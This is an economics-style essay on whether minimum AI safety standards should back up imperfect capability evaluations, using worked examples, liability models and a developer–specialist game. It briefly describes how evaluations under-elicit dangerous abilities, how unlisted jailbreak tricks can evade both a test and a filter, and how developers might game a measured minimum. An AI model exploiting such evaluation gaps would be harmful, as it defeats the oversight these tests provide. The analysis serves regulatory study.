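# Minimum safety standards as a backstop to imperfect AI safety tests

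## What a safety floor is and what it stands behind

A minimum AI safety standard is a requirement that a developer must meet whatever its tests of the system show. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's published policy for its most capable AI models, contains one. Microsoft first screens a model on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier abilities, a deeper assessment examines whether it could give serious help to someone who wants to, for example, build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Staff then rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each danger. Microsoft may release a model rated low on all of them, but must still keep it under what the company calls "robust baseline security protection". This requirement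 applies to every model that enters the first screening, however good its later results are.

The main thing to secure is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that give the model its abilities. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own machines, train away its refusals and keep it permanently. Theft of a model correctly assessed as harmless would cost Microsoft money and do little damage to anyone else. But if the assessment was wrong, secure storage keeps a dangerous model away from thieves, and the developer can still restrict or withdraw it once somebody notices the mistake.

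Microsoft's assessment is a *primary test*, the main procedure by which a developer or regulator judges whether a system is safe enough. An audit can also be a primary test, as can a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The duty to secure the weights is a *floor*, a minimum requirement that applies whatever the primary test finds. It is also a *backstop*, a floor meant to limit the damage when the primary test is wrong. Some floors are not backstops. A rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine would apply regardless of any evaluation, but it addresses deception and would be just as useful if every evaluation were perfect.

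Secure storage is a *required safeguard*, a protection that the developer must have in place. The other kind of floor is a *measured minimum*, a score or performance level that the system must reach. A regulator might rule that no chatbot may go on sale unless it refuses at least 95 of 100 preset requests for help with making explosives, however persuasive the developer's safety case. A measured minimum is a test, so it can go wrong as other tests do. An inspector can check a required safeguard by looking at the developer's locks and logs, without finding out what the model can do.

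### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A *false pass* is a dangerous system that the primary test lets through. A *false fail* is a sound system that it stops.

False passes can arise because testers see only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. The developer Anthropic (2023) publishes its own lapses alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling many answers and keeping the best) or chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step). The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but someone intent on misuse would probably try both techniques.

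Outside evaluators also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous and their conclusions less certain, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes from a broad reading of the literature that safety benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, partly because they cover only some risks and don't estimate the probability of real-world harm. This conclusion covers only benchmarks, and a trial in which people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help might be a better basis for that judgment.

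False fails have different causes. For example, a model may do very well on a written virology quiz but be of no use to anyone working in a laboratory.

A regulator can reduce false passes by making the pass mark stricter, but this usually produces more false fails. In an invented example, a regulator gives 100 models a danger score from 0 to 100. Ten of the models are dangerous, and they score 45, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. Of the 90 safe models, 60 score below 40, 20 score in the forties, 8 in the fifties and 2 in the sixties.

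| Regulator stops every model that scores | False passes | False fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 or more | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 1 | 10 |
| 40 or more | 0 | 30 |

Stopping the last two dangerous models means stopping 28 more sound ones, because the two groups' scores overlap. If every dangerous model outscored every sound one, the regulator could set the mark between the two groups and make no mistakes. Moving the mark on the same test mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a test that separates the groups better can reduce both.

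One existing rule makes the pass mark stricter. It is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for evaluations that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The margin should reduce false passes but cause some false fails.

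A safety floor adds requirements for models that pass a test, without changing the pass mark. Suppose the regulator in the example stops models at 60 and also requires secure storage for every model that passes. Ninety models pass, of which 88 are safe and two are dangerous. Secure storage adds cost without benefit for the 88, but makes the two dangerous models harder to steal. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the cost of storage, the harm the two could do and how much of that harm the storage would prevent.

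Secure storage protects against theft, but not against a customer who misuses the model through the ordinary product. And a model that wrongly passes a test gets only the protection the floor provides. For a model with a high rating, Microsoft lists measures such as encryption, tight limits on access to the weights, and mock attacks by specialists who try to steal the weights. It gives no such list for the baseline. A model that deserved a high rating but got a medium one would have the baseline and perhaps little more.

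### Floors and thresholds

People easily mistake the many thresholds in AI rules for safety floors. A *coverage threshold* determines whom the rules apply to. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, a rough measure of the computing used). Being above or below this threshold does not show whether a model is safe. If a model is below it, the developer does not owe the duties that the threshold triggers.

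Coverage still matters, because a floor protects only against the models it covers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would owe these duties. In a statement on the final text, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. A threshold that captures too many models makes a floor expensive, but capturing too few is in a way worse, since a small but dangerous model could then escape both the primary test and the floor.

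A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which stricter duties begin. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by the evaluation organisation METR, finds that most of them set such thresholds and check evaluation results against them. Anthropic calls its version "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of biological skill, for example, the company must bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such step. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed the stricter tier, ASL-3, but the company prepared it because it thought that upcoming models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

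The safeguards behind a capability threshold may be much stronger than any floor. But the test is the switch. If the evaluators underestimate the model, the stricter duties never begin, and so they are missing in exactly the case for which one would want a backstop. (A developer can of course act early, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but then it is relying on its judgement and not on the threshold.)

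Microsoft's framework applies a coverage threshold, a floor and a capability threshold in sequence. Laws such as the AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act determine which models Microsoft must screen, as does the amount of computing used when it substantially retrains an existing model. All screened models receive baseline security, and those rated high or critical also receive the remaining safeguards.

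In practice, a safety floor can depend partly on the tests it is meant to back up. Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, which looks like a floor. But a model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one he can get for free. However, someone has to judge that the model is less capable, and if they use the same kind of evaluation that failed to reveal a danger, the mistake can also remove the duty to secure the model.

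Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from a conditional duty towards an unconditional one. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) once a model crossed a certain threshold of ability in AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Some months earlier, it had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on the test alone, which is the reason for any backstop. This floor is weak, though, because a report by itself doesn't prevent any action.

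### The theory of the second best

A floor of this kind is crude. In the invented example, the regulator burdens 88 sound models to reach two dangerous ones. An obvious objection is that if a precise instrument exists, the regulator has no reason to add a blunt one.

Economists have a general answer to complaints of this form, the theory of the *second best*, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. The second best is the best policy available when some defect cannot be removed. They showed that rules that would be ideal without the defect may no longer be right when it is present. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the idea with a cook who has promised friends a chocolate cake and finds that there is no chocolate. The cook would do better to buy a cake or make something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

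Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz reproduces, was an economy with three sectors. One is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a regulated monopoly. Ordinarily the regulator should set the regulated monopoly's price at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. But because the other monopoly can't be changed, the best price is generally higher.

Suppose the untouchable monopolist sells coal and the regulated firm sells gas. The high price of coal pushes some buyers to gas even though coal would serve them better at its true cost. If the regulator lets the price of gas rise a little, some of these buyers return to coal, which is a gain. Other buyers switch from gas to goods from the competitive sector, which is a loss, but a tiny one at first because anyone who leaves over a small price rise barely preferred gas. The first small step away from the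 ideal rule therefore does more good than harm. The regulator should stop raising the price when the loss from a further increase would match the gain.

In AI safety, the defect is the error in the primary test. With a perfect test, the best rule would be to put safeguards on every dangerous model and leave the others alone, and a security duty for all would be pure waste. A regulator with an imperfect test can't follow that rule. It can put safeguards on every model that *fails* the test, but that may not be the best rule available. Adding a security duty for all may make up for some of what the test misses.

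Second-best theory can reasonably be applied to AI regulation, though the subject is far from coal and gas. *Second‐Best Theory*, a survey of sixty years of research, lists limited government information among the sources of the defects the theory addresses, and a regulator who cannot tell which models are dangerous has that problem. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and shows how the theorem can apply in many other fields. The paper extends the theorem to moral and political principles. It does not prove anything about safety rules, which would need their own account of what is being maximised and what constrains it.

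The theorem also does not justify adding requirements indiscriminately. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when several departures from the ideal exist, removing one may not help and adding another may be an improvement. But adding one can also do harm. Suppose a developer with a fixed safety budget pays for a new security requirement by cutting the evaluation team. The model weights are safer, but the test gets worse, and the extra false passes may do more damage than the added security prevents. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) restated the theory's finding that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

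Second-best theory refutes the claim that adding a crude rule to a precise one must be a mistake, but it does not show that any particular floor is a good idea. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as an exercise in "filling imaginary economic boxes". That complaint has some force for AI, because the most important quantity is the number of dangerous models that pass the tests, and these are very hard to count. A dangerous model that passes looks just like a safe one until something goes wrong.

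Anyone considering a floor therefore needs evidence on three questions. The first is when a floor is justified, given its cost and how often the primary test errs. The second is how developers respond to it. A floor matters only if it is *binding*, meaning that it forces a developer to do something it would not otherwise have done, and a security rule may change little at a company that already guards its weights against competitors. The response may also involve more than one firm, since a *general-purpose developer* builds the base model and a *specialist* adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice, and each may leave the safety work to the other. The third question is how developers game a floor, or how it becomes too costly. *Gaming* means raising a test result without a matching gain in safety. For example, a developer who trained a chatbot to refuse only the regulator's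 100 set requests about explosives would meet the measured minimum but leave the public about as exposed as before.

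## Theory: when a floor is worth its cost

A floor is worth its cost if its benefit on the unsafe systems that pass the test exceeds its cost on all the systems it covers. A fuller invented example can show the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Developers submit 100 AI systems to a regulator. Eighty are sound and 20 are dangerous. On the market, each sound system would do 1 unit of harm and each dangerous one would do 50. Every system on the market also brings 10 units of benefit, so a sound system has a net benefit to society of 9 units and a dangerous one has a net harm of 40. The primary test passes 95% of the sound systems and 30% of the dangerous ones.

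The market therefore gets 76 sound systems, worth 684 in total, and 6 dangerous ones, which cause 240 in harm, for a net value of 444. Releasing all 100 systems would give a net value of −80, so the test is worth having despite its mistakes.

Now the regulator adds a required safeguard that costs 2 per released system and prevents 60% of the harm the system would do. The safeguard prevents 30 units of harm on a dangerous system, a net gain of 28, but only 0.6 on a sound system, a net loss of 1.4. The gains on the 6 dangerous systems total 168 and the losses on the 76 sound ones total 106.4, so the net value rises by 61.6 to 505.6.

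The same calculation works for any floor of this type. Let *D* be the number of dangerous systems that pass the test and *S* the number of sound ones. Each dangerous system would do harm *H* and each sound one harm *h*. The safeguard costs *c* per system and removes a share *r* of the harm. The floor is worth its cost when

*D* × (*rH* − *c*) > *S* × (*c* − *rh*)

The floor is worth its cost when the harm it avoids on the false passes, minus its cost on them, exceeds its net cost on the sound systems. In the example, the net cost on the sound systems is 106.4. If the test passed all 20 dangerous systems, the floor's net benefit on them would be 560. The floor therefore breaks even when the test passes 19% of the dangerous systems (106.4/560). If the test passed only 15% of them, the floor would cost more than it saved.

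Even with the test's error rates unchanged, the safeguard would cost more than it saved if a dangerous system did less than about 33 units of harm, if fewer than 14 of the 100 systems were dangerous, or if the safeguard cost more than about 2.75 per system.

False passes are hard to count, but a regulator only needs to judge whether their rate is above or below the break-even point, and a misjudgement near that point loses little. At a false-pass rate of 15%, the unnecessary safeguard loses 22.4, against a net value of 564. Wrongly omitting the safeguard could also lose more than wrongly requiring it. Omitting it would forgo a gain of 453.6 if the test caught no dangerous systems, while requiring it would waste 106.4 if the test caught all of them. This favours a cheap floor when the regulator is very unsure about the test and the potential harm is large, but not an expensive one, because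 the waste on sound systems grows with the cost of the safeguard.

The example also assumes that developers behave the same with or without a safeguard. If they put less effort into their own testing because one exists, more than 6 dangerous systems will get through.

### Independent errors

The analysis so far assumes that the safeguard works as well on the dangerous systems that the test missed as on any others. That assumption may be badly wrong. Suppose evaluators test a chatbot with a list of known tricks for extracting weapons advice, and the required safeguard is a filter built from the same list. A chatbot that is vulnerable only to tricks not on the list will pass the test, and the filter won't stop those tricks either.

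If the safeguard works on only one in four of the dangerous systems that the test missed, it works on an average of 1.5 of the 6 and prevents 45 units of harm. Subtracting the safeguard's cost of 12 on those 6 systems leaves a gain of 33. The loss of 106.4 on the sound systems is unchanged, so the floor now leaves society worse off by 73.4. The floor would break even if the safeguard worked on about four of the six.

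A regulator could easily miss the problem. It would be natural to try out the safeguard on the 14 dangerous systems that the primary test caught, because those are the known ones, and the safeguard might work on all of them. But the test already keeps those systems off the market. The floor's value depends on the six that the test missed, which nobody has identified.

A measured minimum raises the same difficulty more directly, because it is a second test. The safeguard could be replaced with a second test that has the same error rates as the first, costs nothing to run and can veto any system that passed. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it passes 30% of the 6 dangerous systems, or 1.8 on average, and wrongly stops 3.8 of the 76 sound ones. The net value is 577.8, which is higher than with the safeguard.

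If the second test misses the same 6 dangerous systems that the first one missed, all of them stay on the market. The second test still stops 3.8 sound systems by mistake, and the net value falls to 409.8, below the 444 that the regulator had with no floor.

| Policy in the invented example | Sound systems released | Dangerous systems released | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary test alone | 76 | 6 | 444 |
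| Test and a safeguard that works on all missed systems | 76 | 6 | 505.6 |
| Test and a safeguard that works on one in four of them | 76 | 6 | 370.6 |
| Two tests with independent errors | 72.2 | 1.8 | 577.8 |
| Two tests that miss the same dangerous systems | 72.2 | 6 | 409.8 |

Complete overlap is an extreme case. The second test's benefit would offset the harm from its false fails if it caught just one in seven of the dangerous systems that the first test missed. But real tests cost money, and if the second test cost more than about 0.88 per system tested, the safeguard would be the better choice even if the two tests' errors were fully independent.

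Two capability evaluations are likely to share many of their errors. If one team underestimates a model because of weak elicitation, a second team that uses the same methods will probably underestimate it too. Secure storage of the weights is more plausibly independent of these errors, since it works equally well whether or not anybody has understood what the model can do. But it is not independent if evaluators first decide which models need it, as under the European Commission's exemption for less capable models.

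### A minimum standard alongside liability

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In their models, the main tool is liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, and the floor is a minimum standard of care that everyone must meet beforehand. Like a test, liability treats dangerous and harmless firms differently, and it has predictable weaknesses.

Shavell's 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, published as an article the next year, compares liability with regulation and then combines them. In the model, each party can spend an amount *x* on care to lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so parties that could do more harm should take more care. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across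 the group.

Liability makes use of the parties' knowledge. If every party had to pay in full for the harm it caused, each would choose the right level of care without instruction. But victims may not sue, and a party can't pay more than it owns. If a firm could cause $100,000 of harm but has only $60,000 in assets and faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit, it will take only as much care as it would if the harm were $30,000.

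A minimum standard works without lawsuits and regardless of a party's assets, but the regulator can't adjust it to each party. When used alone, the best single standard is the level of care that suits a party whose potential harm is average. It is too strict for safer parties and too lax for more dangerous ones.

When a minimum standard and liability both apply, each party takes the higher of two levels of care, the one the standard requires or the one liability induces. Liability pushes the more dangerous parties above the standard, and the standard raises the care of parties whose expected payments are too small to make them careful enough. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability. Lowering a stand-alone standard would reduce every party's care, but with liability in place it would reduce care only among the parties at the standard, which could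 do the least harm. The regulator should set the standard to suit the average harm of those parties, which is lower than the average for everyone.

Under Shavell's proposition, the joint standard is lower than the stand-alone one if liability would induce the most dangerous parties to take more care than the stand-alone standard requires. If lawsuits are unlikely enough or parties' assets are small enough, the two standards are equal and liability adds nothing. If every party would certainly face a lawsuit and could pay in full, the best standard is zero.

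In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best stand-alone standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care.

| Assets of each party | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Parties that the standard constrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
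| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the first two cases the standard constrains only the parties that could do the least harm, which is a problem for anyone who wants a backstop against the worst harms. The most dangerous parties still take too little care, because their liability stops growing once the harm exceeds their assets. The standard constrains them only in the third case, when liability is too weak to push anybody above it. A catastrophic AI accident would probably resemble the third case, because the damage could exceed any developer's assets and might be hard to trace to one AI model. Shavell says that liability may be seriously inadequate for risks of this type, such as nuclear accidents and drugs with harmful side effects. For the worst AI harms, Shavell's model therefore gives little support for a floor much lower than the one a regulator would set without liability.

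The best joint standard also depends on how much the regulator and the parties each know about the harm. In an extension of the model, part of the potential harm is common to all parties, and only the regulator knows its size. The parties estimate it at $10,000, and they have the assets and lawsuit risk in the table's first row. The best joint standard is $70 if their estimate is right and $81 if the true figure is $20,000. It is zero if the true figure is zero, because liability then already makes the parties careful enough. An AI developer usually knows its own model better than a regulator does. But a regulator that collects incident reports from many companies might know more about a hazard they share, which would be a reason for a higher floor.

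The conclusion about lower standards also applies to a primary test. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example could choose a stronger safeguard, which costs 5 per system and removes 90% of the harm. With no test, all 100 systems are on the market and their average harm is 10.8. The stronger safeguard produces a net gain of 472, compared with 448 for the ordinary one. With the test in place, average harm among the released systems falls to about 4.6. The ordinary safeguard still produces a net gain of 61.6, but the stronger one produces a net loss of 71.6, because the test has already removed much of the harm that would have justified the extra cost.

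Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1990, traced the weakness of liability to a different source: firms must choose their level of care before they know what a court will demand. They studied negligence, a rule under which a firm pays only if its care fell below the level a court considers adequate. Extra care makes accidents less costly and a finding of negligence less likely. If the firm is only slightly unsure what the court will demand, it takes too much care, because spending a little more makes it much less likely to owe damages. If it is very unsure, a little more care hardly changes that likelihood, and it takes too little. It also takes too little if additional care is expensive enough, or if it expects courts to be sufficiently lenient.

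A minimum standard helps in this model only if the firm would otherwise take too little care. If uncertainty about the court has already made the firm too careful, a minimum makes matters worse, because raising the minimum always raises care, even when the firm already exceeds the minimum. The firm knows that no court will accept less than the minimum, so it puts more weight on the stricter demands that remain possible and goes above the minimum to protect itself. Kolstad and colleagues therefore found that the minimum should be below the socially best level of care. A minimum set at the best level would push firms past it, unless they saw no chance of the court's demand falling at that level.

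These results need more assumptions than the article states. In a comment on the article, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the article's central cost equation doesn't hold under its general assumptions. The court's view of adequate care depends on the same uncertain facts as the damage, so the damage a firm expects *if the court finds it negligent* may differ from the damage it expects overall. The equation does hold under mild extra assumptions, for example that damages equal the harm expected beforehand and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on those facts.

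*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) raised a more damaging objection. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a regulator could achieve the ideal outcome with a standard alone, so the model can't explain why liability would be used as well. Shavell's model depends on courts persistently failing to adjust damages for the injurers who escape lawsuits. If half of all injurers escape, courts could double the damages for the rest, and expected payments would then match the harm. Schmitz proved that, when damages are scaled up in this way and all injurers have equal wealth, combining liability and regulation never beats the better of the two used alone.

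Combining liability with a safety standard is again worthwhile if injurers' wealth varies. Poor injurers can't pay the scaled-up damages and need the standard, while rich ones respond to liability. If enough injurers are poor, the combination is best, and the standard is again lower than it would be without liability. This holds only if the regulator must set one standard for everybody. If it could set one for the poor and none for the rich, no injurer would need both. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports using both because liability cannot fully compensate victims for death or serious injury.

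### Repairing the primary test instead

Schmitz's objection also applies to AI floors. If the main test has a known defect, the regulator might do better to fix it than to add a crude safeguard behind it. In the invented example, each additional dangerous system that the test stops is worth 40. Cutting the false-pass rate from 30% to about 22% would gain as much as the safeguard does, and cutting it below 19% would make the safeguard a net loss.

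*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), works out what a well-designed primary procedure might look like. In its model, one developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users. Society doesn't know how much harm the system would do to third parties. A larger trial is more likely to produce information about this harm but exposes more people to it while the trial runs. In a second period, the system goes to everyone or comes off the market. The developer ignores most of the harm to others and is at least as optimistic about it as the regulator, usually more so, and neither can persuade the other by argument.

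The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm done to others. If the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, a tax on actual harm works perfectly, because the developer weighs the same costs as society. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little. If the regulator thinks a release would do 100 units of harm and the developer thinks it would do 10, a developer who expects 50 in revenue will go ahead, because it expects a tax of only 10. A cap on what the developer can be made to pay weakens the tax further.

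The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate. This works in the second period, when the regulator can effectively ban a system it considers harmful by taxing away all the revenue from it. It works less well for the trial, because an optimistic developer overrates the chance of a favourable result and so wants to run the trial on too many people. The right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator can't observe. If the regulator asks, the developer will claim to be more pessimistic than it is, because pessimists pay less. If the regulator sets a single tax rate for all developers, it can only aim at an average degree of optimism, so the trial will usually be the wrong size.

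Guerreiro and colleagues propose that, when uncertainty is high, the regulator directly cap the number of users in a trial, then approve the system or order its withdrawal based on the result. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the cap, so each runs one of exactly that size. The regulator gets the best outcome without knowing what anyone believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as a recent example of a limited trial. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, so the example shows that such trials can happen but not that a regulator would choose the right size.

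This is a strong argument for staged approval over taxes, but a weaker one against floors. The regulator in the model can limit, approve or withdraw a system, but cannot approve one with a safeguard. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore never compare staged approval with and without a floor. Their "best outcome" can also still include mistakes, because they judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, and some uncertainty remains even after an informative trial. A regulator that approves every system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms will still approve some that turn out to be dangerous. These are false passes, and the condition for a worthwhile floor still applies to them.

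If a trial in the earlier example uncovered three of the six dangerous systems that the test missed, the net value would rise by 120 to 564, ignoring the cost of the trial and any harm during it. That is almost twice the gain from the safeguard. Then adding the safeguard would lose 22.4. But if the three remaining systems would do 100 units of harm each, perhaps because a limited trial tends to miss rare disasters, the safeguard would gain 67.6. A better primary procedure reduces the number of false passes, and whether a floor is still worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining ones would do.

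The model also assumes that the trial produces a public signal, which the regulator sees as clearly as the developer does. Outside evaluators of AI models often lack that kind of access, as Charnock and colleagues found. A developer that runs the trial and reports the results could leave out the awkward ones. (Jürg Blum has argued, about banks, that a crude floor can itself make truthful reporting more attractive.)

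Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what approval regulation needs by looking at medicines, where it is best established. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the firms that make it, measure its risks, and see when firms are developing and testing something. Drug regulators meet these conditions fairly well. For example, they know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have well-tried methods for estimating how often serious damage will occur. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits less well. The regulated product is hard to define because several organisations may contribute to one system. Some of the possible harms are also so poorly understood that nobody can attach a probability to them, and a trial can't settle the probability of a harm that nobody thought to look for. The most useful required safeguards against such harms are those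 that don't depend on anyone identifying the harm in advance, such as secure storage or the ability to shut a system down.

Staged approval also works only if the regulator can reverse a release. In the model, a system does no further harm once the regulator withdraws it after the trial. If withdrawal is impossible, the trial serves no purpose, and the best rule is to permit only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms on the regulator's initial estimate.

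An AI release is reversible only while the weights stay secure, since a developer can't withdraw a stolen copy. Capping the number of users doesn't prevent theft, so a regulator that relies on staged approval needs the weights to be stored securely from the first day of the trial.

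## Theory: how developers respond to a floor and get round it

The break-even condition for a floor takes developers' behaviour as given, but a developer may respond to a new minimum by changing how much safety work it does and how much it leaves to others. If a specialist firm turns another developer's general-purpose model into a chatbot for hospitals, a regulator who wants a minimum safety standard for the chatbot has to decide which of the two firms must meet it.

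### A weak floor on the specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this choice as a game played in a fixed order. The regulator announces the floors, and the firms agree how to share the revenue from the finished product. The developer then chooses how safe to make the base model. The specialist sees that level and either raises it or leaves it unchanged. Finally, the product goes on sale and earns more the safer it is. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

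In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings the base model to level *b*, and the specialist brings the finished product to level *s*. If each firm gets half the revenue and every cost and revenue figure in the model equals 1, their profits are:

developer: ½*s* − *b*²

specialist: ½*s* − (*s* − *b*)²

Because of the squared terms, each further step in safety costs a firm more than the last, while buyers pay the same for every step.

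With no regulation, the specialist keeps adding safety until the next step would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens 0.25 above wherever the developer stopped. Any safety the developer adds therefore raises the finished product's safety by the same amount, and the developer also stops at 0.25. The product's final safety level is 0.50, and each firm makes 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach at least 0.38 and puts the duty on the specialist alone. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.38, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. Before the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the specialist would have added its usual 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.38 by itself, so the developer earns 0.19 without spending anything. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing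 0.25, so it cuts its investment to zero. The specialist's profit falls to about 0.046, which is still better than walking away.

The developer stops because its work no longer makes the final product safer. When the specialist does only enough to meet the floor, anything the developer adds just reduces what the specialist has to spend. The developer gets none of that saving because the firms have already fixed their shares.

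In this example, every floor above 0.375 and below 0.5 backfires. With a lower floor, the developer earns more by investing as before, so nothing changes. A floor of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than it was, as long as the firms stay in business. A regulator who compared a floor of 0.38 with the products already on the market would conclude that it wasn't binding, because it becomes binding only after the developer has withdrawn its effort.

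Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs have this shape and a fixed split gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. When that share is a quarter, the range runs only from about 0.44 to 0.5.

Laufer and colleagues also study a fuller version in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. In their simulations, when the floor applied only to the specialist, the developer put all its effort into performance and left the safety work to the specialist. They found that a floor on the developer alone never backfires, but that floors on both firms can. Adding a token floor for the developer doesn't solve the problem. In the simple game, if the specialist's floor is 0.45 and the developer's is 0.1, the developer does only the required 0.1, earns 0.215, and the product ends up at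 0.45.

### When the firms can renegotiate

The fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.38 depends on the firms still splitting revenue equally after the floor is introduced. In an appendix, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split and choose the one with the highest joint profit. Without a floor, they again choose half each. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer's share rises to 351/400, or about 88%. The developer brings the base model to 0.245, and the specialist adds the same amount to bring the product to 0.49. Safety still falls, but only by 0.01, and the developer keeps working on safety. The specialist's profit, however, drops to zero.

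If the firms bargain in this way, a floor of 0.38 no longer backfires. They would settle on a developer's share of just under 0.48, at which the developer still prefers to invest, and safety would stay at 0.50. Only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 would reduce safety, by at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 0.125 under the fixed split. Laufer and colleagues report that the 0.49 example also backfires in simulations under three other standard bargaining rules. A floor can therefore backfire even when the split isn't fixed, though how much safety falls depends on how the split is set. A regulator should worry most where firms have signed long contracts before a rule takes effect.

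### Floors on both firms

Stronger floors have a very different effect in the same game.

| Floors, with revenue shared equally | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
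| 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist, the product is twice as safe as in the unregulated market and both firms earn more. Without the floors, both firms do too little safety work, even judged by their own profits, because each pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in.

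The developer and the specialist can't fix this with a promise. Suppose they agreed, without a regulator, that the developer would raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist would then raise it to 1. Once the developer had spent its money, the specialist would make 0.3125 by adding only its usual 0.25, but 0.25 by keeping to the agreement. If the specialist broke the agreement, the developer would be left with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't make the investment. Floors on both firms make the agreement enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly ask for regulation.

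A floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces the same safety but divides the work less well. The developer does just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out, and the specialist makes no profit. Any unexpected cost would then drive the specialist out and take the product off the market. The developer's floor doesn't increase final safety here, but it gives the specialist some margin to absorb such a cost.

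The model's implications for a backstop are limited because its buyers pay for safety, and the range of harmful floors widens with the price they pay. If they paid a fifth as much, unregulated safety would be 0.1, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 would backfire. If they paid nothing, developers would provide no voluntary safety for a floor to reduce. A hospital will pay for a chatbot that gives reliable advice, but it will probably pay much less to stop strangers from using the underlying model to plan an attack, which is the sort of harm a backstop is mainly for. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry for ordinary product quality than for harm to outsiders.

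The specialist can also supply any safety that the developer leaves out. This is plausible for refusals and content filters, which either firm could add, but not for secure storage of the weights when only the developer holds them. For example, a hospital supplier that reaches the model through the developer's servers cannot secure those servers, so the developer cannot leave that work to the supplier.

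### A model without backfiring

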